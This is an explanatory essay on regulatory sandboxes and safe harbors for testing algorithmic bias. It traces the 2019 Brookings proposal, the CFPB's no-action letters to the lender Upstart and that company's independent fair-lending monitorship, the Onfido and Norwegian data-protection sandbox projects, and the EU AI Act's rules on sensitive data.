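# Regulatory sandboxes for testing algorithmic bias mitigation: the 2019 Brookings proposal and what followed

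## What the 2019 Brookings report proposed

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system that scores or sorts people gives one group worse results than another without good reason. Lenders, employers and courts use such systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail, and a system that learns from past decisions can repeat the prejudice in them. Bias mitigation means changing a system's data, training or use to reduce these unjustified differences.

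A firm that wants to attempt it runs into legal trouble early. It usually needs sensitive data, meaning data that reveal traits such as race, ethnicity or health, and privacy law may restrict their use. Whatever the firm then finds could become evidence against it. A regulatory sandbox is one proposed way around the problem: a firm tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, and the regulator relaxes some rules or gives the firm tailored legal advice. (Programmers use the same word for an isolated test environment, which is a different thing.)

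Nicol Turner Lee, Paul Resnick and Genie Barton applied the sandbox idea to bias in *Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation*. Brookings, a nonprofit research organization in Washington, presented the report at a public event on May 22, 2019. Turner Lee was then a fellow at its Center for Technology Innovation and was the center's director by 2021 (Brookings, 2021). Resnick was a professor of information at the University of Michigan, and Barton ran the Better Business Bureau's Institute for Marketplace Trust. They wanted Congress to create sandboxes and safe harbors for work against bias. They also asked "operators" to write voluntary bias impact statements, which would answer questions about an algorithm's purpose, data, testing and affected groups. They used "operators" to mean the firms and public bodies that build or use algorithms to make decisions about people.

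The report drew on two roundtables with 40 participants from universities, companies and civil society groups. The participants included its three authors, who say in a footnote that the recommendations are their own and do not represent a consensus among the others. Eight participants worked for Facebook, Google or Microsoft. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft gave Brookings general, unrestricted support, and Resnick, a co-author, was a consultant to Facebook. Brookings disclosed the support and the consulting, and stated that no donation had influenced the findings. Large operators of algorithms stood to gain from part of the report, especially the suggested relief from liability, though none of this shows that a donor shaped the text.

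### Why finding bias takes sensitive data

The Brookings report defines an outcome as biased when it systematically disfavors members of a group and no relevant difference between the groups justifies the harm. This definition is meant to cover two concepts from US discrimination law. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. The report's example of disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, the 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer whose test score and diploma requirements favored white applicants and had no correlation with the jobs. The report acknowledges that lawmakers and courts did not shape either concept with AI in mind. For example, a model can learn to treat similar people differently without being told to.

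A lender needs group labels to compare its approval rates across groups. For example, suppose a hypothetical lender receives 800 applications from group A and 200 from group B, and its model approves 480 from A and 80 from B. If the lender doesn't record group membership, it sees only the overall approval rate of 56%, which hides the gap between the 60% rate for group A and the 40% rate for group B.

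Deleting the group field from the model's inputs would not close that gap, because other inputs can stand in for it. Zip code, for example, can be a strong proxy for race. The Brookings report cites Amazon's same-day delivery service. Amazon chose neighborhoods based on the number of Prime members, the distance to a warehouse and the supply of drivers, and ended up excluding poor, mostly African-American areas. Amazon also had a recruiting model that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Its engineers removed the terms they had caught, but the company scrapped the model because they could not be sure it wouldn't produce the same ranking in another way.

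A gap of 20 points is only a reason to look further, because under the second half of the report's definition, it counts as bias only if no relevant difference explains it. Solon Barocas, a Cornell researcher, said at the roundtables that an accurate model may still produce unequal outcomes, and that people will disagree on whether that is unfair. Another approach is to compare error rates. The report's example is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica found that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants who were equally likely to reoffend. Northpointe, the developer, answered that among defendants with the same high score, Black and white people reoffended at almost equal rates. In general, no model can equalize every kind of error rate at once, so somebody has to choose which to prioritize.

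The lender also never learns whether the 440 people it turned down would have repaid, so it cannot count its wrongful refusals unless it lends to some of them. This is a reason to prefer live trials, which sandboxes offer, over desk studies.

### Sandboxes, safe harbors and no-action letters

Financial regulators were using sandboxes before the 2019 Brookings report proposed them for testing algorithmic bias mitigation. In *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) described its plan for a "safe space" where firms could try products on real customers without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences. The agency could use several legal tools within this program.

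One was the no-action letter, in which a regulator tells one firm that it does not intend to enforce a named law against a described practice, without changing the law itself. The FCA planned to issue such letters only where it was reasonably satisfied that a test broke no rule, and warned that a letter would not limit a firm's liability to its customers. A test that did break a rule needed a waiver, which the FCA could grant only within limits set by statute and never for requirements from EU law. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave the online lender Upstart a no-action letter in 2017.

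A safe harbor, by contrast, is a rule stating in advance that specified conduct will not count as a violation. Anyone who meets its terms can rely on it without applying to a program.

Turner Lee and her co-authors argue for sandboxes because law lags behind technology. Some uses of algorithms, they say, have no counterpart in existing regulation. Lawmakers could stretch old rules or write new ones against harms nobody has yet seen, but a temporary reprieve from regulation would let the technology and its rules develop together. Their precedent is financial technology, or fintech. Ordinary rules still apply where a fintech firm does what a bank does, and the sandbox covers only new practices. Because firms get more leeway in the sandbox, regulators must oversee them actively until both the products and the rules have matured.

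The opening premise fits bias poorly because lending, hiring and renting are old activities already covered by discrimination law. The report itself lists the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. A credit model may be new, but the duty not to discriminate when granting credit was already 45 years old in 2019.

The precedent Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton cite is also narrower than they suggest. In *A Financial System That Creates Economic Opportunities* (2018), the U.S. Treasury called for a system "similar to" a regulatory sandbox for financial services. Its *Table of Recommendations* first calls on federal and state financial regulators to coordinate relief under existing law. If they failed, Congress was to act, overriding state law if necessary. The Brookings proposal goes straight to Congress and extends the idea from finance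 to algorithms in general. The Treasury's stated purpose was innovation. The closest it came to algorithmic bias was a separate recommendation that regulators let banks and other lenders test newer credit models and data sources, which it thought could widen access to credit.

By then, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had supported 50 firms out of 146 applicants in the first two rounds of its sandbox, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*. This is good evidence that firms want supervised tests and that a regulator can run them, but it is little evidence about whether such tests reduce bias.

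### The safe harbor and the Section 230 analogy

The Brookings report contains two safe harbors but does not distinguish between them. The narrow one would protect the collection of sensitive personal information specifically to detect and mitigate bias. It directly addresses the lender's problem, since the lender could record group membership, run the comparison and face no penalty for holding the data.

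The report's other proposal is much wider. It suggests that operators of algorithms could be exempt from liability in some contexts, while protections would remain where harms are easier to identify. The model is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which, according to the report, freed websites from liability for their users' actions and helped companies such as Facebook and Google grow. Congress later narrowed Section 230 to exclude sex trafficking.

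The analogy to Section 230 holds in one respect, which is that Congress can exempt a class of conduct in advance and withdraw part of the exemption when harm appears. It fails on responsibility. Section 230, as the report describes it, protects a company from liability for what other people do, whereas a lender that turns down group B has made the decision itself, using a model it chose. The rejected applicant has no third party to sue. The growth of internet companies also isn't evidence of whether immunity makes firms look harder for their own mistakes.

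US credit law has a closer model, which the Brookings report does not mention. In 1996, Congress created a privilege for lenders' self-tests under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and a parallel one under the Fair Housing Act (Federal Reserve Board, 1997). The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* gives the terms for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender may, for example, send fictitious applicants to its branches to see whether staff treat them alike. Government agencies and applicants cannot obtain the results or use them to prove a violation of the Act. If the test shows that a violation more likely than not occurred, the lender must take corrective action or lose the privilege.

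This privilege rewards a firm for looking for discrimination and requires it to correct what it finds, but it suits algorithms badly. It covers only tests that create new information, and the CFPB expressly excludes statistical analysis of existing loan files. If the hypothetical lender already had group labels on file, its comparison of 60% with 40% would not be protected, though a survey conducted to collect those labels might be. A lender also loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses any part of the results to the public, which conflicts with one purpose of a sandbox, letting regulators and other firms learn from the test.

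### The bias impact statement

Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton want operators to write the three-part statement at the design stage, after checking the proposed algorithm against discrimination law.

The first part of the template covers which decisions need scrutiny. The operator asks who could be harmed by undetected bias, and how badly, and takes special care in areas that already have legal protections, such as housing, employment, credit, criminal justice and health care. The operator then considers whether the training data are diverse and reliable enough, how to detect bias, and what threshold to set for measuring and correcting it. The second part covers incentives: what the operator gains from the algorithm, what could go wrong, and how anyone would know. The report proposes that policymakers and consumers reward good practice, perhaps with public recognition. In the third part, the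 operator explains how it involves other people, including whether civil society organizations have a role in the design and how users' complaints reach the developers. Further questions cover the diversity of the design team and the cultural settings in which the algorithm will run.

These are sensible questions, and the hardest for the invented lender would be the one about a threshold, such as whether a gap of 20 points is too large or whether 10 would be acceptable. The template leaves that decision to the lender, which also measures the gap. The report recommends regular audits and describes third-party audits as valuable, but the statement does not require one.

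Other proposals at the time were more demanding. The AI Now Institute at New York University had proposed algorithmic impact assessments for government agencies, with notice to affected people and a period for public comment. The Brookings report described that model as lacking forethought and oversight, though its own template provides for neither notice nor comment. In Congress, the sponsors of the Algorithmic Accountability Act wanted to require large companies to conduct assessments (FCW, 2019). Their bill would have given the Federal Trade Commission two years to write the rules.

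The Brookings report does not make a completed bias impact statement a condition of entry to a sandbox. It treats the statement as a form of self-regulation, separate from any relief Congress might grant. Requiring the statement for entry would have given the regulator a written record of the firm's purpose, data and threshold before the test began.

### Which rules would a sandbox relax?

Only three paragraphs of the long Brookings report cover sandboxes and safe harbors, and they give too little detail for an agency to build a program. The report names no regulator and no statute to waive. It proposes a temporary reprieve from regulation but does not say how long it should last. It also sets no criteria for entry, chooses no measure of fairness, and provides no remedy for people harmed by a test.

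The British plan had included most of these elements four years earlier. Under the FCA's criteria, an applicant had to show a genuine innovation, a good prospect of benefiting consumers and a real need for the sandbox. The agency and the firm would then agree on the test's limits, outcome measures and customer safeguards, and the firm would submit a final report. The agency considered several arrangements for customers who lost money, including requiring the firm to compensate all losses and to prove in advance that it could pay. These details matter because, as the OECD's *Regulatory sandboxes can facilitate experimentation in artificial intelligence* warns, poorly specified sandboxes can harm consumers and data protection.

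Congress could not simply copy the fintech rules either. A lender that wants to check an ordinary credit model for bias may have no innovation to show, and would therefore fail the first criterion. Compensation is also harder. Suppose the lender tries a revised model and approvals in group B fall from 40% to 35%. Ten more people in every 200 are denied a loan, and it would be difficult to identify them or determine what each has lost.

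The proposal's largest gap is over which rules would still apply in a sandbox. Elsewhere, the Brookings report asks Congress to clarify how civil rights laws apply online, and it expects better design once operators understand that these laws may be "more or less non-negotiable". That seems to rule out a temporary exemption from discrimination law. Yet Brookings's summary of the launch panel described sandboxes as letting companies experiment "without fear of repercussions" and safe harbors as clarifying which activities comply with existing discrimination laws.

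Privacy rules are the more likely target for a waiver, because they are the only obstacle to bias testing that the report names. Its two examples are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and proposed federal privacy legislation in the United States. But Congress cannot suspend a European regulation, and the American bills were not law, so in 2019 a US sandbox aimed at those two constraints would have had nothing to waive. At most, it could have been an exception written into a future privacy act.

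Relief from privacy rules would also have solved only the first of the lender's problems. The lender could attach the group labels and discover the gap. If it then gave group B a lower cut-off score, it would be treating applicants differently because of a protected trait, which is disparate treatment. If it left the model alone and could not justify the gap, it would risk a disparate impact claim, with its own analysis as evidence. Given these risks, a cautious lawyer might well advise the lender not to test for a gap at all.

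Suspending discrimination law during the test would remove that fear, but it would also take legal protection away from the applicants the report aims to protect. Congress could have taken a less drastic approach, modeled on the self-test privilege. Lenders would remain liable for their decisions, but their test results would be privileged if they corrected the problems the test found. Congress would have had to extend the privilege to statistical analysis of a lender's own files and let lenders publish their results without losing protection.

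## The US no-action letter for Upstart's lending model, 2017 to 2022

The closest US case to the Brookings proposal began 20 months before it. In September 2017 the CFPB issued its first no-action letter to Upstart, a California company whose online platform scores applicants for personal loans. Upstart's machine-learning model considers an applicant's education and employment history as well as credit scores and income. Upstart argued that this extra information helps people with short credit histories, whom conventional scores serve badly. But the college someone attended can also act as a proxy for race, a risk the Brookings report illustrated with zip codes.

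Upstart wanted the letter because it could not tell what the law required of such a model. In its 2020 application for a second letter, it wrote that regulators expected lenders to test statistically for disparate impact, but had declined to say which results would suggest a violation when a lender used AI.

### What the CFPB promised and what Upstart owed

In the 2017 letter, CFPB staff said they had "no present intention" of recommending action against Upstart under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The statement covered one model for one kind of unsecured loan and lasted three years. The CFPB (2017) wrote that the letter was neither a waiver nor a safe harbor, that it did not bind the agency, and that staff could revoke it at any time. The agency did not expect courts or other government bodies to defer to the letter. Rejected applicants and states could still sue Upstart for discrimination.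 The CFPB's *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025) later confirmed that such letters could never bind states or private plaintiffs.

The second letter, dated November 30, 2020, made a stronger promise. *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020), a summary on the law firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor, reports that the CFPB now said outright that it would not bring an action for 36 months. The promise also now covered the agency's powers over unfair, deceptive and abusive practices. Still, both letters only lowered the chance that one federal agency would enforce the ban on discrimination.

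In return for the 2017 letter, Upstart accepted a confidential compliance plan, tested its model for discrimination and sent the CFPB information every quarter. The 2020 terms came closer to a real search for bias. Upstart had to test periodically whether the model disadvantaged any group and whether it predicted equally well for each. It also had to research less discriminatory models that would still meet its business needs, give the CFPB access to the code that implemented the plan, and notify the agency before significantly changing the model.

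### The comparison with a traditional model

Upstart tested its model against a hypothetical one that used conventional application and credit-file data and no machine learning. Upstart built this traditional model itself, using items such as monthly income and debt-to-income ratio, along with its own approximation of the credit-score variables in simple lending models, and checked that it would pass fair-lending tests. It then compared how many of its applicants each model would approve, and at what price. To test for bias, it checked whether its own model produced greater disparities by race, ethnicity, sex or age than the traditional one. If so, it would check whether people from different groups with the same predicted risk defaulted at the same rate.

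The CFPB published highlights of Upstart's results in August 2019, three months after the Brookings report. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional model, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. Approvals rose by between 23% and 29% in every race, ethnicity and sex group tested, and roughly doubled for people with near-prime credit scores of 620 to 660. Upstart found no disparities that called for further analysis under its compliance plan. These results all came from Upstart, and the CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter* states that the agency did not separately replicate the simulations and analyses.

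The results are reasonable evidence that Upstart's model would approve more of its applicants than a conventional model. They are much weaker evidence about bias, because Upstart compared each group's results under the two models.

Suppose a traditional model approves 40% of group A and 20% of group B, and a new model approves 50% and 25%. Approval rates have risen by a quarter in both groups, but the new model still approves B's applicants half as often as A's, and the gap has grown from 20 percentage points to 25. A firm that looked only at the relative increases would report equal progress for both groups.

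Upstart's published range allows a rough check of the same kind. If every group's approval rate rose by between 23% and 29%, the ratio between any two groups' rates could have changed by only about 5% in either direction. A ratio of 0.80 under the traditional model, for example, would have ended up between 0.76 and 0.84. Upstart's model therefore mostly preserved any inequality in the traditional model. The CFPB did not publish the approval rates themselves, so readers could not tell how large that inequality was.

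### What an outside monitor found

Groups outside the government scrutinized Upstart more closely. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a study of lenders' use of education data. It found that a sample graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay more for an Upstart loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the findings. On December 1, 2020, the day after the second letter, Upstart, the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The CFPB was not a party to the agreement.

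Relman Colfax divided the approval rate of a protected group by that of a control group, which for Black applicants was non-Hispanic white applicants. If this ratio was below 0.90 and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, the firm looked for a less discriminatory model. The 0.90 threshold was stricter than the 0.80 rule of thumb that US employment regulators use. In the example above, both models would score 0.50 and fail.

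At this stage the firm chose not to adjust for creditworthiness, since even a legitimate lending criterion may have a less harmful substitute. It also lacked data on which protected groups applicants belonged to, so it had to estimate their membership. It left American Indian and multiracial applicants out of the test because the estimates for them were too unreliable.

The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in the first and third quarters of 2021 and again in the first quarter of 2022, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022). No other tested group's ratio fell below 0.90, and differences in interest rates stayed within the firm's threshold. The firm found no evidence that individual variables were acting as close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age, though its method could not detect proxies that the model formed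 by combining variables. It drew no legal conclusion and noted that such disparities are not unusual in credit models and do not prove a violation by themselves.

Upstart held a no-action letter in all three quarters. The 2019 results could still be correct, since they concerned an earlier version of the model and a different comparison. But a model can do no worse than a traditional one and still approve Black applicants at a markedly lower rate than white applicants.

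### The search for a less discriminatory model

Under disparate-impact law as it then stood, a lender could be liable if another practice would meet its business needs equally well and do less harm. Relman Colfax therefore tried many combinations of Upstart's variables, adjusted the model's settings, retrained it, and measured the accuracy and approval ratios of each version. It would not recommend a version that created significant new disparities for another group.

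The hard part was deciding how much accuracy Upstart could reasonably lose. Upstart scored its models with an error measure averaged over several slices of data, and the firm calculated that this average had a standard error of 10 points. It reasoned that Upstart already accepted that much uncertainty whenever it deployed a model. An alternative whose average error was no more than 10 points higher should therefore count as good enough. The firm focused on two candidates, which it called Model 2 and Model 4:

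| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished. The firm recommended that Upstart apply the method to later versions instead.

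The profit estimates are shaky because they assume that Upstart's existing model predicted correctly. Relman Colfax knew it did not, and Upstart had no repayment records for people it had rejected. In a separate experiment, an alternative model did 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from a later quarter. This suggests that a measured loss of accuracy may matter little in practice. Relman Colfax was cautious about the result because the experiment used a simplified model and some of the later data had influenced the alternative's design.

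Upstart replied that its model approved 43% more Black borrowers than traditional credit-scoring models did, and at lower interest rates. It called the remaining disparities "an industry-wide challenge", according to American Banker's *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The comparison with traditional models did not address the gap between Black and white applicants under Upstart's own model.

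By March 2024 Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, and had improved the disparate-impact tests it ran before each model update. But it rejected the tolerance for lost accuracy, arguing that its business depended on giving investors the most accurate predictions possible. Relman Colfax warned in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), that lenders who insist on equal accuracy will "rarely if ever" adopt a less discriminatory model, though it conceded that a court might take Upstart's side. The monitoring ended without resolving this dispute, which resembled Upstart's complaint in 2020 that regulators would not say what counted as an unjustified disparity.

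### Why the letter ended in June 2022

On April 13, 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it planned to add a significant number of new variables to its model. The CFPB asked for more time to review them. Upstart then applied to shorten the letter's term from 36 months to 18, which would have made it expire that May. The CFPB terminated the letter on June 8. Upstart explained that it needed to keep its risk models up to date "during a period of significant economic change", and added that the agency was moving away from arrangements with individual companies.

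The CFPB received reports from Upstart for almost five years, but said in the termination order that it had not endorsed the model or done the analysis needed to decide whether the model violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) quotes the agency as saying that it could not responsibly keep the letter in force without more rigorous monitoring, which would take more time and resources.

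Upstart changed its model faster than either the CFPB or Relman Colfax could review it, having released nine major versions between 2014 and 2020. A regulator supervising a model like this would need either enough staff to test new versions quickly or an advance agreement on which changes the firm may make without asking.

### The CFPB's sandbox and no-action policies since 2019

The CFPB issued a new no-action policy in September 2019 and used it for Upstart's second letter. It also ran a Compliance Assistance Sandbox, under which it approved a paycheck-advance product from Payactiv in December 2020, a case that did not involve testing for bias. That approval ended in June 2022, after the CFPB found evidence that Payactiv was using it in marketing to suggest an official endorsement.

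The CFPB reviewed the policies in 2022, concluded that they had failed to encourage innovation that benefited consumers, and rescinded them. It was also unhappy about their effect on competition. Other companies had similar models, but Upstart became a market leader after receiving its letter, and outsiders seemed to read the letter as official approval.

In January 2025 the CFPB reissued both policies with tighter conditions. It would no longer give a no-action letter to only one firm on a given topic, and would invite competitors to apply. It would publish applications for 60 days of comment and forbid recipients to advertise their letters. A letter would last two years and lapse automatically if the firm materially changed its product without approval. The agency expected to decide on complete requests for changes within 30 days. This target addressed the delay that had driven Upstart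 out, but the policies did not provide the staff to meet it. They also did not require firms to publish the results of bias tests.

The new policies lasted four months. On May 12, 2025, the CFPB announced it was withdrawing 67 guidance documents, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists both policies among them. The agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but there was no sign of a replacement by late 2026. Lenders may also have less reason to seek a letter now, because the CFPB had rolled back its fair-lending rule by mid-2026, as Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reported.

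## Data-protection sandboxes in Britain and Norway, and the EU rule on sensitive data

Upstart's no-action letters dealt with discrimination law, but Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton had named privacy law as the obstacle. Regulators in Britain and Norway soon had to work out what privacy law allowed a firm to do about bias.

The British case involved Onfido, a company that checks people's identities online for banks and other clients. A new customer photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and Onfido's software estimates whether the document is genuine and whether the two faces match. Onfido suspected that its face matching worked better for some populations than others. From July 2019 to August 2020, it took part in the regulatory sandbox of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator. According to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report*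 (2020), Onfido's stated aim was to measure and reduce this bias while complying with data-protection law.

### The legal advice to Onfido

Onfido already had the images because many clients had agreed to let it train its software on their customers' photographs. To compare groups, it also had to label the images, and it did this using the country that issued each identity document. The holder of a French document, for example, was classed as "French/European".

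The ICO thought these labels would probably reveal people's racial or ethnic origin, which would make them special categories of personal data, the GDPR's term for sensitive data. The biometric data Onfido derived from the faces probably did not count as sensitive during training, because Onfido was not then using it to identify anyone. Preparing the bias test therefore created sensitive data that ordinary training did not involve.

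The GDPR prohibits the use of such data unless an exception applies. The ICO advised that Onfido could probably rely on one in Britain's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets organizations use certain sensitive data to check whether different groups receive equal opportunity or treatment. Under that exception, Onfido could not use the data to make decisions about particular individuals or in a way likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and it had to leave out anyone who objected. It also needed a written policy on compliance and on how long it would keep the data.

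The ICO gave Onfido advice but no exemption. British law already contained something close to the narrow safe harbor in the Brookings report, but Onfido had not been confident that it covered country labels. The ICO advised only on data protection and did not address what would happen if Onfido found discrimination and someone sued.

The right to object was also hard to use in practice. Many clients put their own branding on the screen where customers upload their photographs, so customers may never see Onfido's name and would find it hard to object to its research. Onfido's contracts required clients to inform their customers, and it referred objections back to the clients. The ICO considered this probably sufficient, though it was still working out how privacy notices should work when several companies handle the same data.

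### What Onfido's experiment found

Four Onfido researchers, including Bruveris and Gietema, published the experiment in February 2020 as *Reducing Geographic Performance Differentials for Face Recognition*. They used 6.8 million pairs of selfies and document photographs. Europe supplied 61% of the pairs, Asia 4.7% and Africa 0.5%.

Their software converts each image into a list of numbers and accepts a pair as a match if the distance between the two lists is below a threshold. The false acceptance rate is the share of mismatched pairs (one person's selfie with another person's document) that the software accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine pairs that it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate, so the researchers compared models at a threshold that let through one mismatched pair in 100,000 overall.

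They started with a network trained on public photographs of faces. It rejected more than 20% of genuine pairs, which made it useless for Onfido's purposes. Further training on Onfido's own images cut false rejections to 0.6% but widened the differences between continents. The false acceptance rate for African pairs was now about one in 1,000, which was 100 times the overall rate and 63 times the European rate.

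The researchers tried to close the gap with weighted sampling, which changes how often each group appears in training. The network trains on sets of three images, two of the same person and one of somebody else, and learns to place the matching images closer together and the third farther away. The researchers chose third images that the network still failed to separate clearly from the matching ones. With random sampling, a batch of 10,240 pairs would contain only about 50 from Africa, so the network would get little training in distinguishing African faces from one another.

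In one version, Bruveris and colleagues gave Africa and Asia a weight of 3 and the other four groups (Europe, America, Oceania and documents of unknown origin) a weight of 1. The weights add up to 10, so African pairs made up 30% of the draws instead of 0.5%. Onfido needed no new photographs, since training used the existing African ones about 60 times as often.

Another version adjusted the weights as training went on. The researchers regularly measured the false acceptance rate (FAR) within each group and calculated a target weight:

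target weight = FAR^λ, where λ = log₁₀ 4 ≈ 0.6

A group with ten times the error rate of another therefore got four times the weight. Each new weight combined 20% of the target with 80% of the previous weight to prevent sudden swings.

Both versions worked about as well as sampling every continent equally often. The gap between Africa and Europe fell from a factor of 63 to 2.5. Training on single-continent batches failed because the network kept getting better on Africa and worse on Asia, then the reverse.

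A 25-fold reduction is large, and it answers the objection that a firm must first collect a balanced dataset. But some of it may only have reversed the widening of the gap caused by the previous training step. The network with the factor of 63 was also a starting point for research, so Onfido's customers may have faced a different gap.

Weighting by continent left large differences within Asia, where the false acceptance rate was about 8 in 100,000 overall but about 50 in 100,000 within China. The researchers then weighted by country, which reduced false acceptances further in most countries but produced a slightly higher false rejection rate than the unweighted model. Women's false acceptance rate had been about twice men's. Both rates fell, but men's fell proportionally more, so the relative gap widened. Bruveris and colleagues did not attribute the geographic differences to ethnicity alone,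 because cameras and the security features printed on documents also vary by country.

The fall from 63 to 2.5 also concerns only one kind of harm. A high false acceptance rate makes it easier for an impostor to use someone else's document, so the original gap mainly exposed holders of African documents to fraud. The ICO described the goal as access to services for people from all backgrounds. The fall does not measure that access, because genuine customers' ability to open an account depends on the rate of false rejections.

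The ICO relied on Onfido's own account of its success, much as the CFPB had relied on Upstart's figures. The ICO wrote that Onfido "has indicated" that the results appeared successful, and that the company was "reportedly" reducing bias significantly. Onfido's result is still easier to judge than Upstart's, because the researchers published the size of the gap, their method, a failed attempt and the side effects. They withheld the images, citing data-protection obligations, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

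Onfido told the ICO it would keep using a mixture of these methods when it retrained its software. The sandbox plan also called for continuous monitoring of bias, but the ICO published no figures from this monitoring.

### Two Norwegian projects

Norway's Data Protection Authority created a sandbox for responsible AI in 2020 and planned for four projects a year, according to *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025). This sandbox, too, gave advice. In *NAV*, its summary of a project with the national welfare agency of that name, the authority explained that its conclusions are neither binding decisions nor prior approval.

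NAV wanted to use machine learning to predict how long people would remain on sick leave. It must hold a meeting with the person, the employer and the doctor by the 26th week of leave unless the meeting is clearly unnecessary, and it has to decide in week 17 whether to hold it. The predictions would help its advisers avoid unnecessary meetings.

NAV entered the sandbox with a tool that was almost ready to use and learned that it might have had no legal right to build it. The project's final report, NAV (2022), explains that the law lets NAV use someone's information to decide whether that person needs a meeting. But training a model requires the records of many people who have long since returned to work, including diagnoses and free text from their sick notes, and the statutes do not clearly allow this use. Without a legal basis for developing the model, NAV could not use it either. The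 regulator advised that any further development would need new legislation.

The Norwegian Data Protection Authority acknowledged that testing the model for discrimination raised a separate conflict, between privacy and fairness. If a model uses age but not ethnicity, the agency can compare age groups with the data it already has, but to compare ethnic groups it must process personal data that the prediction does not require.

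NAV's case supports the Brookings argument for changing the law better than Onfido's does. The ICO could point Onfido to an existing exception, whereas the Norwegian regulator had no clear one to offer NAV and could not create one by giving advice. But the main legal gap in NAV's case was about building the model at all, so a safe harbor limited to bias testing would not have filled it.

The other Norwegian project dealt with a tool at Akershus University Hospital that analyzes electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to help predict heart failure. Norway's Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud took part, according to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority's *Reports from the sandbox projects*. The hospital could therefore get advice on discrimination law, which Onfido's project had not covered.

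*Fairness in Artificial Intelligence*, a two-page 2023 paper by Ranjbar, Skolt and other staff of the hospital and the two public bodies, reports that the risk of bias in the tool was low. It adds that data on traits protected by Norwegian discrimination law, such as ethnicity, are generally unavailable, and that using such data may conflict with other rules. The paper gives no error rates by group, so the low rating is an expert judgment that, at least in the published account, nobody had checked against results for different groups of patients.

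The paper also notes that a biased algorithm might still count as fair if patients end up receiving the same treatment, because regulators may consider the whole course of care. This is reasonable, since a doctor can overrule a bad prediction. But a hospital would need the same missing data to prove equal treatment.

### The EU's permission to use sensitive data

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in lending, hiring and medicine. Article 10 requires providers of these systems, meaning the organizations that develop them or put them on the market, to examine their data for harmful biases and take steps to correct any they find. Article 10(5) originally allowed providers to use sensitive data for this purpose where strictly necessary.

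To use sensitive data to correct bias, a provider had to show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough, and record the reasons. It had to restrict reuse of the sensitive data, protect them with measures such as replacing names with codes, and control and document access. It could not share them with other parties, and had to delete them once it had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended, whichever came first.

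The EU rule is close to the narrow safe harbor in the Brookings report, since any firm that meets the conditions may use group labels. But it only removes a barrier in privacy law. The rest of the GDPR still applies, and the article does not stop a rejected applicant from using the test results to prove discrimination.

Two of the conditions could also hinder outside scrutiny. Read literally, the ban on sharing would prevent an independent monitor such as Relman Colfax from seeing the group labels. The duty to delete is a problem for models that change often, because a firm cannot test the next version with labels it has deleted.

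The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation dated July 8, 2026, deleted Article 10(5) and moved its conditions to a new Article 4a. It also extended the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, meaning the organizations that use them, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Article 4a does not require these added groups to look for bias, and the permission covers them only where the bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

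The wider scope would matter to an EU company doing Onfido's work. The Act does not generally treat software that only confirms a person's claimed identity as high-risk, so Article 10(5) would not have covered such a company.

### What the AI Act's sandboxes relax

Article 57 requires every EU country to set up at least one AI regulatory sandbox, alone or with other countries. A firm agrees on a plan with the authority and then develops and tests its system for a limited time before releasing it. The test may take place in real-world conditions.

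The Act still applies during the test, but the authorities may not fine the firm for violating it if the firm keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws, such as the GDPR, if the authorities responsible for them took an active part in supervision and gave guidance on compliance. The firm remains liable for damage to third parties, and the authority can suspend the test if it finds serious risks that the firm cannot reduce.

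For a lender, this would resemble Upstart's no-action letter, which also left rejected applicants free to sue. Relief from fines under discrimination law would depend on whether the body that enforces that law had joined the project, as the Ombud did at Akershus.

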